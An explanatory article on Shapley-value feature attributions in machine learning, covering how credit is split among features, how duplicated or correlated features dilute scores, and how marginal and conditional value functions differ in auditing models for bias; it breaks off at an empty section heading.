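# Faithfulness of feature attributions: how credit spread over many weak contributors misleads readers

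## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among features?

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a signed number for its share of that output. A feature is an individual input to the model, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age or a word in a sentence. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. One of the most popular ways to calculate these numbers uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for how a group should split what its members earned together.

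People want attributions because they cannot read most modern models directly. Nobody can follow a prediction through two thousand decision trees by hand. So researchers use post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains the model's output after training. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) list feature-attribution scores as a common form of post-hoc explanation and warn that such explanations can mislead, change erratically or be manipulated.

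*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. The model gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with a baseline of 32% for any passenger. The attribution assigns the whole rise to her being female. Her third-class ticket lowers the prediction, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

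Those scores are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. Global scores summarise a feature's importance over a whole dataset, and are often computed by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ranked genes this way in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using data from leukaemia patients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can rank high globally but hardly matter for a particular prediction.

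An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Anyone who has heard "women and children first" will find the Titanic attribution plausible, even if the model relied on something else.

### Averaging over orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it in a form that is easy to calculate with. The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each player receives the amount they add on average when they join.

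One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove for nothing. Suppose one player owns a left glove and two others each own a right one. The left glove's owner adds a dollar unless he arrives first, so he adds it in two thirds of the orders. A right glove's owner adds a dollar only if he arrives after the left glove's owner and before the other right glove's owner, which happens in one of the six orders. The left glove's owner therefore gets 2/3 of the dollar, and the other two get 1/6 each.

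In symbols, let n be the number of players and v(S) what a set S of them earns on its own, with v equal to zero for the empty set. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount that i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: the players ahead of i can line up in |S|! ways and the players behind in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. So the formula is the average over orders, with the orders that give the same answer bundled together.

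When Shapley values are used to explain a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings. For example, a lender's model might score loan applicants on two features, income and debt. The baseline score, with neither known, is 50. For one applicant, the score is 60 with only income known, 54 with only debt known, and 70 with both known. Income and debt therefore share the 20 points above the baseline.

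| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Debt, then income | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

Income gets 13 and debt gets 7. Income's 13 is the average of what it adds in the two orders, 10 and 16, so revealing or hiding the applicant's income would not change the score by 13.

With more features, each feature's contribution can vary more from one order to another. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the chance of survival for an eight-year-old boy in first class on the Titanic. His age raises that chance in all 25 orders sampled, by about 0.25 on average. His fare and class raise it in some orders and lower it in others, and their scores are 0.01 and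 0.02. A score near zero can therefore be the average of positive and negative contributions.

### Why this rule and no other

The usual argument for averaging over orders is that no other rule satisfies all four of a set of properties.

Efficiency, which some papers call completeness, requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline. Here 13 + 7 = 20. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. The dummy property requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires that if one game's earnings are the sum of the earnings in two other games, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in those two. This helps with a model that adds up many trees, because the scores for the separate trees add up to the scores for the whole model.

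Štrumbelj and Kononenko break a prediction into the separate effects of each set of features, which makes it easy to see why the properties determine the answer. Income alone adds 10 points and debt alone adds 4. Together they add 20, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the pair has a joint effect of 6. Each effect can be treated as a separate game. In the game worth 10 whenever income is present, debt is a dummy, so income gets all 10. Likewise, debt gets all 4 in the game worth 4 whenever debt is present. In the game worth 6 only when both are present, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 3 each. By additivity, income gets 10 + 3 = 13 and debt gets 4 + 3 = 7. The same method works for any number of features, with each joint effect split evenly among the features that produce it.

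The proof is only as persuasive as the properties it assumes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping symmetry, dummy or additivity allows other rules. For example, the even split of the 6 points follows from symmetry. Someone who thought income deserved more of the joint effect, because it had the larger effect on its own, would not be making a mathematical mistake.

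### What a set of features is worth

The formula needs a number for every set of features, but most models cannot score an applicant whose debt is blank. A value function is the rule that assigns a number to a set of features when the others are treated as unknown. The usual approach is to fill in the unknown features many times, run the model each time and average the outputs. The 60 points for "income alone" are such an average, taken over possible debts.

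When a set includes income but not debts, the value function has to fill in the debts. A marginal (or interventional) value function does this without regard to the applicant's income, for example by drawing debts from everyone in the data. A conditional (or observational) value function fills in debts that are likely for someone with that income. The choice makes no difference if income and debt are statistically independent, but it can change the scores if they are correlated. The four properties hold either way, since they govern only how to divide the credit once every set of features has a value.

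The baseline is also a choice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the model's output over all possible feature values, counting each as equally likely, whereas SHAP averages it over the data.

The computation required grows rapidly with the number of features. Ten features form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the scores, either by sampling some of the orders or by using the structure of a particular kind of model.

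### From regression to SHAP

Shapley's rule came into statistics through a long-standing problem in regression, which fits an outcome as a weighted sum of predictors. Analysts want to divide the variance the model explains among the predictors. This is simple when the predictors are uncorrelated, but when two are correlated, the one that enters the model first gets credit for the variance either could have explained, so the shares depend on the order of entry.

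Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging the shares over all orders in 1980. Kruskal made the idea known in 1987, but Grömping (2007) writes in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that he mainly recommended a slightly different, non-additive variant. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, arrived at the 1980 method through game theory and offered the Shapley value as a remedy for the distorted coefficients that correlated predictors produce. Grömping lists several more reinventions under other names, so averaging over orders apparently comes naturally to people who have this problem, whether or not they have heard of Shapley.

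Shares of explained variance describe a model's fit to a whole dataset. The 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same averaging to single predictions, and it gives a good reason for considering every set of features. Earlier general-purpose methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the output changed. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1, hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1. These methods therefore assign no importance to either value, which is absurd. The Shapley calculation also includes the case in which both values are hidden, where the chance of getting 1 is 3/4. Knowing that either value is 1 raises that chance to 1, so the two values split the difference of 1/4 and each receives 1/8.

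In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They showed that six existing methods all describe an output as a baseline plus a sum of feature scores, and that among explanations of this form only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. They released a software library with the paper, and the method was then widely adopted.

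The paper also reports an experiment in which online workers read about three men who earn money according to the best quiz score among them. The men answer five, four and zero questions correctly, so they earn five dollars. When asked to divide the credit, the workers agreed far more closely with SHAP, which gives the men 3, 2 and 0, than with the rival methods. This suggests that the Shapley division is plausible, in the sense that people find it natural in a game they can easily understand. It provides little evidence about how faithful the scores are for a model that nobody can understand.

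Two other methods often appear beside SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, that imitates the original near that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how much each feature's movement changes the output along the way.

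Integrated Gradients also satisfies efficiency, but it can divide the credit differently. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from start to end. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output rises only when the second of the two inputs is changed, and each input is changed second in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Whether credit is concentrated on one feature or spread over several can therefore depend on the method as well as the model.

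### The top of the list

Readers usually see Shapley values as a ranked list or a row of bars. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2016) drew red bars for features that push a prediction up and blue bars for features that push it down. They applied the display to a model of 2,000 trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status ranked as the most powerful predictor, which they took as a sign that many people in the data had reported joint incomes. That explanation may well be right, but they inferred it themselves, because the scores gave only the ranking.

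Readers routinely make that step, and it is safest when a few features hold most of the credit. The formula doesn't guarantee that they do. Efficiency fixes the total but not how thinly it is spread. The lender's 20 points could be split between income and debt, at 13 and 7. In a larger model, they could instead be 2 points for income and 0.3 points for each of sixty other features. The second case is a diffuse attribution, meaning that no small set of features holds most of the credit. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is shown, so LIME limits the number of features it shows. A short list is easier to read, but the features it omits still hold their share of the credit.

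The scores may misdescribe the model, for instance because the value function evaluated the model on applicants who could not exist, or the reader may misread correct scores. When income scores 2 points and sixty other features score 0.3 each, income tops the list by a wide margin, but a reader who takes it for the reason has accounted for only a tenth of the 20 points.

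## Why does credit split among features that carry the same information?

Datasets often hold the same information more than once. A lender may have an applicant's income from both a tax return and payslips, and a hospital may run several blood tests that rise and fall together. Such features tend to get lower Shapley values than any one of them would get without the others. This is called dilution, and it happens because a Shapley value averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features can become known. A feature adds nothing when an exact copy of it is already known, and if two features are identical, each comes after the other in half of the orders.

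### A second copy of income

In the lending example, one applicant scores 20 points above the baseline, with 13 of those points credited to income and 7 to debt. Now suppose we add a second income column to the dataset, identical to the first, and the model still gives every applicant the same score as before.

Under a conditional value function, knowing one income column amounts to knowing both. The expected score is therefore 60 with either copy or both, 54 with only debt, and 70 with debt and at least one copy. (Under a marginal value function, the split would depend on how the model uses each column, and a column it ignored would get nothing.) Three features can become known in six orders:

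| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Copy adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, copy, debt | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Copy, income, debt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Income, debt, copy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Copy, debt, income | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt, income, copy | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Debt, copy, income | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Debt now ranks first, although the same applicant gets the same score on the basis of the same information.

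Kumar and colleagues give general formulas for a dataset with two distinct features and a copy of one of them. With the lender's numbers, they become

φ(debt) = 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 10 = 8

φ(each copy of income) = 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 16 = 6

The fractions are shares of the six possible orders of debt and the two copies of income. Debt comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 4, and after at least one copy of income in the other two thirds, where it adds 10. Each copy of income comes first in a third of the orders, directly after debt but before the other copy in a sixth, and after the other copy in half. With only one copy of income, debt and income would each come first in half of the orders and second in the other half.

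The two copies of income get 12 points between them, down from 13 for the single column, and debt gains the other point. Income loses credit because at least one copy now comes before debt in two thirds of the orders, whereas the single column did so in half. Income adds 10 points when it comes before debt and 16 when it comes after, so its average contribution falls from 13 to 12.

Shapley's glove market has the same structure. The copies split the 10 points that income adds alone, and debt keeps its own 4. The 6 points of joint effect require debt and at least one copy of income, just as a sale requires the left glove and at least one of the two right gloves. Debt therefore gets 2/3 of them, or 4 points, and each copy gets 1. With a single income column, debt and income got 3 each. This shift makes sense in the market because the owner of the only left glove can make the other two owners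 compete, but income and its copy are the same fact in two columns and don't compete.

Two copies of income can also get more credit between them than a single income column would. If the score with both income and debt were 62 instead of 70, the two features would overlap, adding less together than the sum of their separate effects. A single income column would then get 9 points, and two copies would get about 9.3 in total. The two totals are equal only if income and debt have no joint effect.

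More copies make the ranking steadily worse as a guide to what mattered:

| Number of income columns | Each income column | All income columns together | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 9.4 |

Spread across nine columns, income still accounts for more than half of the 20 points, but debt tops the list with eight times as much credit as the next column. A reader who looked only at the first bar would wrongly conclude that debt was the main reason this applicant scored well.

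Kumar and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the analyst must choose which features count as players, because the mathematics does not determine this. They imagine a sensitive feature that matches a non-sensitive one perfectly. If two auditors checked the same model for fairness, and one counted both features as players while the other counted only the sensitive one, they could report different scores for the sensitive feature without either making an arithmetical error.

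### Many measurements of one mechanism

The same thing can happen in science, where researchers often measure one process in several ways. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example with three features, f1, f2 and f3, each of which is on or off with equal probability. The outcome y is on if f1 is on and at least one of the other two is on:

y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3)

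Here the value of a set of features is its mutual information with y, which measures how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about y. The scores are therefore global.

The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. This seems right, since y is never on without f1, while f2 and f3 can substitute for each other. Catav and colleagues then add three duplicates of f1, for four copies in all. Each copy now scores 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 each, so f1 falls from first in the ranking to last.

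The four copies together receive about 0.59 of the credit, only slightly less than the 0.65 for the single original. Each copy receives about 0.15 because that total is divided by four.

Catav and colleagues give the example of a scientist who suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease. She measures many proteins that the mechanism triggers, and their levels are highly correlated because they share that trigger. The credit is split among them, so the more of them she measures, the less important each one looks. If she measured only one protein from some other process, that protein may rank first. This is a problem because the scores are supposed to help her decide what to study next.

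Dilution also occurs with methods other than Shapley values. Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, had already found it in simulations with random forests, the lasso (a regression method that sets many weights to zero) and some related methods. As a group of correlated features grew, the importance of each feature in the group fell, so the rankings became misleading. This could happen in a forest when, for example, ten genes carry the same signal, because one tree may use the first gene and another the seventh, so no single gene appears in many of the trees.

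An earlier paper, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008), found that importance scores for forests instead favour correlated features, for two reasons. Trees tend to select correlated features as they grow, and the usual importance measure, which shuffles a feature's values without regard to the other features, favours them further. This is compatible with credit splitting, because a feature of no use in itself can gain credit by resembling an influential one, while each member of a large group of equally informative features gets little.

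### Partial copies

Features are rarely exact copies of each other outside examples, but correlated features also split credit, and the split becomes more even as the correlation strengthens. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the simplest case, defining the value of a set of inputs as the share of the output's variance that it explains. Suppose the output equals the first of two normally distributed inputs and does not depend on the second, which has correlation ρ with the first. The second input still gets ρ²/2 of the variance, and the first gets the rest. The split is 0.875 to 0.125 at a correlation of 0.5, roughly 0.6 to 0.4 at 0.9, and even at 1.

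A partial copy can also raise the score of a third feature, as the copy of income did for debt. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) consider an outcome that is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. The dataset also contains Q, a proxy for Z. Without Q, Z and W would each get half of the explained variance. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.9, the formula gives Z 0.23, Q about 0.14 and W about 0.64. Z and Q together get less than Z would get without Q, and the difference goes to W, which has no proxy.

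Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that giving credit to a proxy like Q "is not an error". Q helps predict the outcome for anyone who knows W but not Z, and the Shapley value includes that case among those it averages over. They seem right, but a positive score is therefore no evidence that a feature is needed.

A chain of variables makes the same point more starkly. In an example from Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, the second variable is the first plus some random noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. Anyone who knows the third variable can ignore the other two. But they still get credit from the orders in which they come before it:

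| Order | First variable adds | Second variable adds | Third variable adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

The two redundant variables receive 39% of the credit. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that averaging works for measuring how much a feature contributes but should not be used to decide which features to keep.

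### Leaving a feature out

An alternative is to remove a feature, refit the model and measure how much worse it predicts. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO (a covariate is a feature). It corresponds to considering only the orders in which the feature is added last, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders.

LOCO is even more misleading when features are duplicated. Its nearest equivalent in the lending example is the amount each feature adds to the prediction when it comes last. With one income column, income adds 16 points and debt adds 10. With two, each copy of income adds zero and debt still adds 10. A reader could conclude that income doesn't matter, but each copy adds zero only because the other can replace it.

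Medical researchers risk making this mistake. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note that adding genetic data to a model with clinical variables often improves its predictions only a little, which may lead researchers to conclude that genes are irrelevant to the disease. But genes may affect the outcome through the disease's stage, which is already in the model. If researchers then remove the genes, the predictions get only slightly worse because the clinical variables compensate. Van de Wiel and colleagues instead use a form of the Shapley value in a study of relapse among 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They treat the genes as a single player, which also keeps credit from being spread across a huge number of individual genes.

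In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting. They counted each variable at each hour as a separate feature, so a day of data on 14 weather variables gave 336 features. Scores computed by changing one input at a time gave too little credit to inputs that could substitute for one another, whereas the Shapley values still added up to the full total. When they replaced inputs with their averages in order of importance, the Shapley ranking also predicted more reliably which replacements would hurt the forecast.

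So the Shapley value does better than LOCO on duplicates. Whether it does well enough is another matter, and Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that it doesn't. They start from a linear model with d features,

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise

and consider how important X₁ is. Either X₁ matters and the rest do not (γ = 0), or the rest matter and X₁ does not (β = 0). The features are either independent or identical, and X₁ has a variance of 1. That makes four cases, with the Shapley value for case 4 corrected here:

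| Case | What affects Y | Features | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only X₁ | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | Only X₁ | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | All except X₁ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All except X₁ | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

LOCO and the Shapley value both give sensible answers when the features are independent. In case 2, where the d features are identical, LOCO falls to zero and the Shapley value falls to β²/d. If β² is 25, the Shapley value of X₁ is 25 when it is the only feature, 2.5 when it is one of ten identical features and 0.25 when it is one of a hundred. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion.

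The distortion is reversed in case 4, where X₁ gets credit for an outcome it has no part in. Verdinelli and Wasserman print its score as γ²d², which can't be right. The features are identical, so the model's output is γ(d − 1) times any one of them and has a variance of γ²(d − 1)². Efficiency requires the d scores to add up to that variance, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each must be γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, each gets 8.1 out of a total of 81. The printed formula would give each feature 100, which is more than the total. The denominator seems to have been left out by mistake, because a more general formula earlier in the same paper leads to the corrected value. With two features, the corrected value is γ²/2, which agrees with Owen and Prieur's even split. The correction doesn't undermine the argument, since 8.1 is still a lot of credit for a feature that Y does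 not depend on.

Correlation can also move LOCO and the Shapley value in opposite directions. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, where two inputs affect the outcome equally, LOCO falls and the Shapley value rises as the inputs become more correlated. A simpler case, where the output is X₁ + X₂ and each input has a variance of 1, shows why. The output's variance is 2 when the inputs are independent and approaches 4 as they become identical. Each input's Shapley value is half that variance, so it rises from 1 towards 2, while its LOCO value falls from 1 towards zero. Correlated features therefore don't always have low Shapley values. Extra features dilute credit when they repeat information without adding to the total that the features share.

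### Is an equal split fair?

The usual defence of splitting credit is that identical features deserve equal credit. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, point out that measures like LOCO give zero to both of two collinear features (exact linear functions of each other), even if each predicts the outcome well on its own. The Shapley value gives both the same positive score, which they take to show that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features".

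Owen and Prieur defend the equal split even when one input has a far larger coefficient and varies far more than the other. In their example, the function is 10⁶x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is always exactly a million times x₂. The Shapley value gives the two inputs equal credit. Owen and Prieur call this "quite reasonable" because anyone who knows either input can calculate the output exactly. Their argument is hard to dispute if importance means how much you can learn about the output from an input.

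Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the Shapley value shares the signal among correlated features, and that β²/d is somewhat better than zero. But they doubt that this solves the problem. With enough identical features, every score is close to zero, and a user would conclude that none of the features matters even though the outcome depends heavily on one of them. They would rather report that the importance of X₁ can't be determined, because its effect can't be separated from that of its copies in such data. They admit that which answer is correct "is a matter of opinion".

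They also question whether rules for paying players should apply to features at all. The Shapley value averages over every subset of the features, and most subsets make poor models that nobody would use, so it is unclear why a feature's performance in them should count. It is also not obvious that importance should add up to a fixed total. This second objection applies directly to dilution, because the fixed total forces a feature's score down when copies of it are added.

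It is fair to give two identical columns equal credit unless there is some further reason to rank one above the other, such as knowing that one causes the other. But symmetry only determines how the copies compare with each other, not whether income should count as one player or two, and that choice moved debt from 7 points to 8. Each owner in the glove market is a separate person with a separate claim, whereas a column in a dataset is a player only because somebody decided to include it.

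How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the Shapley value when an analyst has to divide credit among several correlated measurements that reflect the same underlying thing. That describes the scientist's proteins quite well, and equal small scores are a reasonable answer if she wants to divide the credit. But she wanted to know whether the mechanism matters, and the individual scores are nearly useless for that unless she knows which ones to add together. Catav and colleagues propose a different rule for her purpose. Duplicating a feature leaves every score unchanged under this rule, but the scores no longer have to add up to the total.

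## Does the credit describe the model or the data?

The conditional value function gave the lender's two income columns equal credit, and would have done so even if the model ignored one of them. When features are correlated, a feature can get credit for how the model uses it or for its correlation with other features the model uses.

Let f be the model, x the input to explain and S the set of known features. The two value functions are

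marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

where E is an average, x_S holds the known values, X_rest stands for the unknown features, and the vertical bar restricts the average to cases that share the known values.

A very small model can show the difference between credit that describes the model and credit that describes the data. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the input has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the baseline is 0, so a total credit of 1 is divided between the two features.

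| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal function then averages x₁ over everyone and gets 0. The conditional function averages x₁ over cases where x₂ = 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 that average is 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives these scores:

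marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55, φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

So x₂ gets nearly half of the credit even though the model never uses it. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that when a model uses only one of two features, the unused one gets half of the change in the expected output that comes from learning its value. The sign of that score also depends on the data. If the correlation were −0.9, x₂ would get −0.45 and x₁ would get 1.45 for the same model and input.

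### Should an unused input get anything?

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. In its example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman. The data also records who lifts well, but the model ignores this. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The model's average output is 0.9, so its output of 1 for a man who lifts well is 0.1 above average.

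Every good lifter in the data is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output to 1, just as learning that the applicant is male does. The conditional scores are therefore 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting. An auditor would conclude that the company weighs strength and sex equally, when it hires on sex alone. The marginal scores are 0.1 for being male and 0 for lifting. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature which never changes the output always gets a score of zero if the unknown features are drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the known ones.

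The conditional scores don't violate the dummy property, though they may appear to, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The property applies to the game, and in the conditional game x₂ adds something, since knowing it raises the value from 0 to 0.9. But people who rely on the property usually want a guarantee about the model, and the conditional value function doesn't provide one.

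Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument for marginal values. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. You find out what an input does by setting it to some value and leaving the other inputs alone. If a loan officer types a different income into the form, the debt field stays the same. The unknown inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, as they do in the marginal value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. On this view, they should have defined SHAP with marginal averages.

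Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, its scores average the results of two causal assumptions. If x₁ drove x₂, x₁ would get the full 1 point. If x₂ drove x₁, x₂ would get 0.9 and x₁ would get 0.1. The averages are 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, so Rozenfeld concludes that the method turns a correlation into causation in both directions at once. The arithmetic is right, but the objection applies only to readers who take the scores as causal effects, not to those who take 0.45 as x₂'s share of the information about the output.

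### Why proxies might deserve credit

There are good reasons to want to know whether a feature affects a decision through other features. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which are closely linked to race in segregated cities. A test of whether the decision uses race directly would find nothing, but race still has an effect through the zip code, which the paper calls indirect influence.

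To measure it, they alter the other features as little as possible until nobody can predict race from them, then run the model on the altered data and see how much accuracy it loses. Deleting the zip code would be cruder because it would also remove any information about the loan that is unrelated to race. This method doesn't use Shapley values, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional value function follows the same principle, because it credits a feature for helping to predict the others.

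*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds that a model's formula can be a poor guide to its behaviour. The researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores. If the original network treated women worse, the adjusted one almost certainly did too, and an auditor who saw only the marginal scores would have missed the bias in the adjusted one.

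So either value function can conceal discrimination. In the moving company example, the conditional scores make direct discrimination look half as large as it is. In the census example, the marginal scores don't show indirect discrimination at all. Having both sets of scores helps an auditor, because if a feature has a marginal score of zero and a large conditional score, the model doesn't use that feature directly but gets its information from other features.

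### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on whether you want to explain the model or the data. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". They support this with one case of each kind.

In the loan example, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, would default. Setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one at a time up to ten, lowered the predicted risk much faster when the features were ranked by marginal score.

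That result was close to guaranteed. For a linear model, the marginal score is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, which is the scale Chen and colleagues used to measure risk, so the score is exactly the amount by which the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average. No other ranking could have done better on this test. The experiment is still a useful illustration of what marginal scores measure, and a rejected applicant who asks what the bank's model held against them is asking for something like it.

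In the biology case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and may keep the wrong one. The dropped genes get no credit under marginal scores but get a share of it under conditional scores. At each position in the ranking, the conditional list included more of the 40 genes than the marginal list did. Spreading the credit helps here because the lab wants to know which genes to test, not which ones a particular lasso kept.

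Frye and colleagues give a more general reason why conditional scores suit this purpose. If a model predicts as well as possible, its conditional value for a set of features is the probability of the outcome given those features, whatever formula the model uses. They checked this on drug-use survey data, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten.

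Many users never make this choice because their software has a default setting. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, default to marginal values. An alternative setting estimates conditional values from the number of training examples that reach each leaf of a tree. But Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly tracked the marginal scores, and Kumar and colleagues note that this method can't credit features that are absent from the trees, so it is a poor tool for finding proxies. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation and recommend that every study report it.

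### The costs of conditional values

To calculate conditional values, you need to know how the unknown features are distributed given every possible set of known ones. That takes a second model, of the data, and any errors in it become errors in the explanation. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, report that fitting a separate regression for each set of features has generally been the most accurate approach but too slow for deep learning. They used TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate option in most of their tests. In the rest, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and took a fraction of the time. The number of sets still doubles with every added feature, so they used small datasets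 in order to cover every set.

The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists, a problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model didn't include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features became relatively less important, although the model hadn't changed. With conditional values, credit spread over many features may therefore reflect how many features the analyst listed more than how the model works.

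### The costs of marginal values

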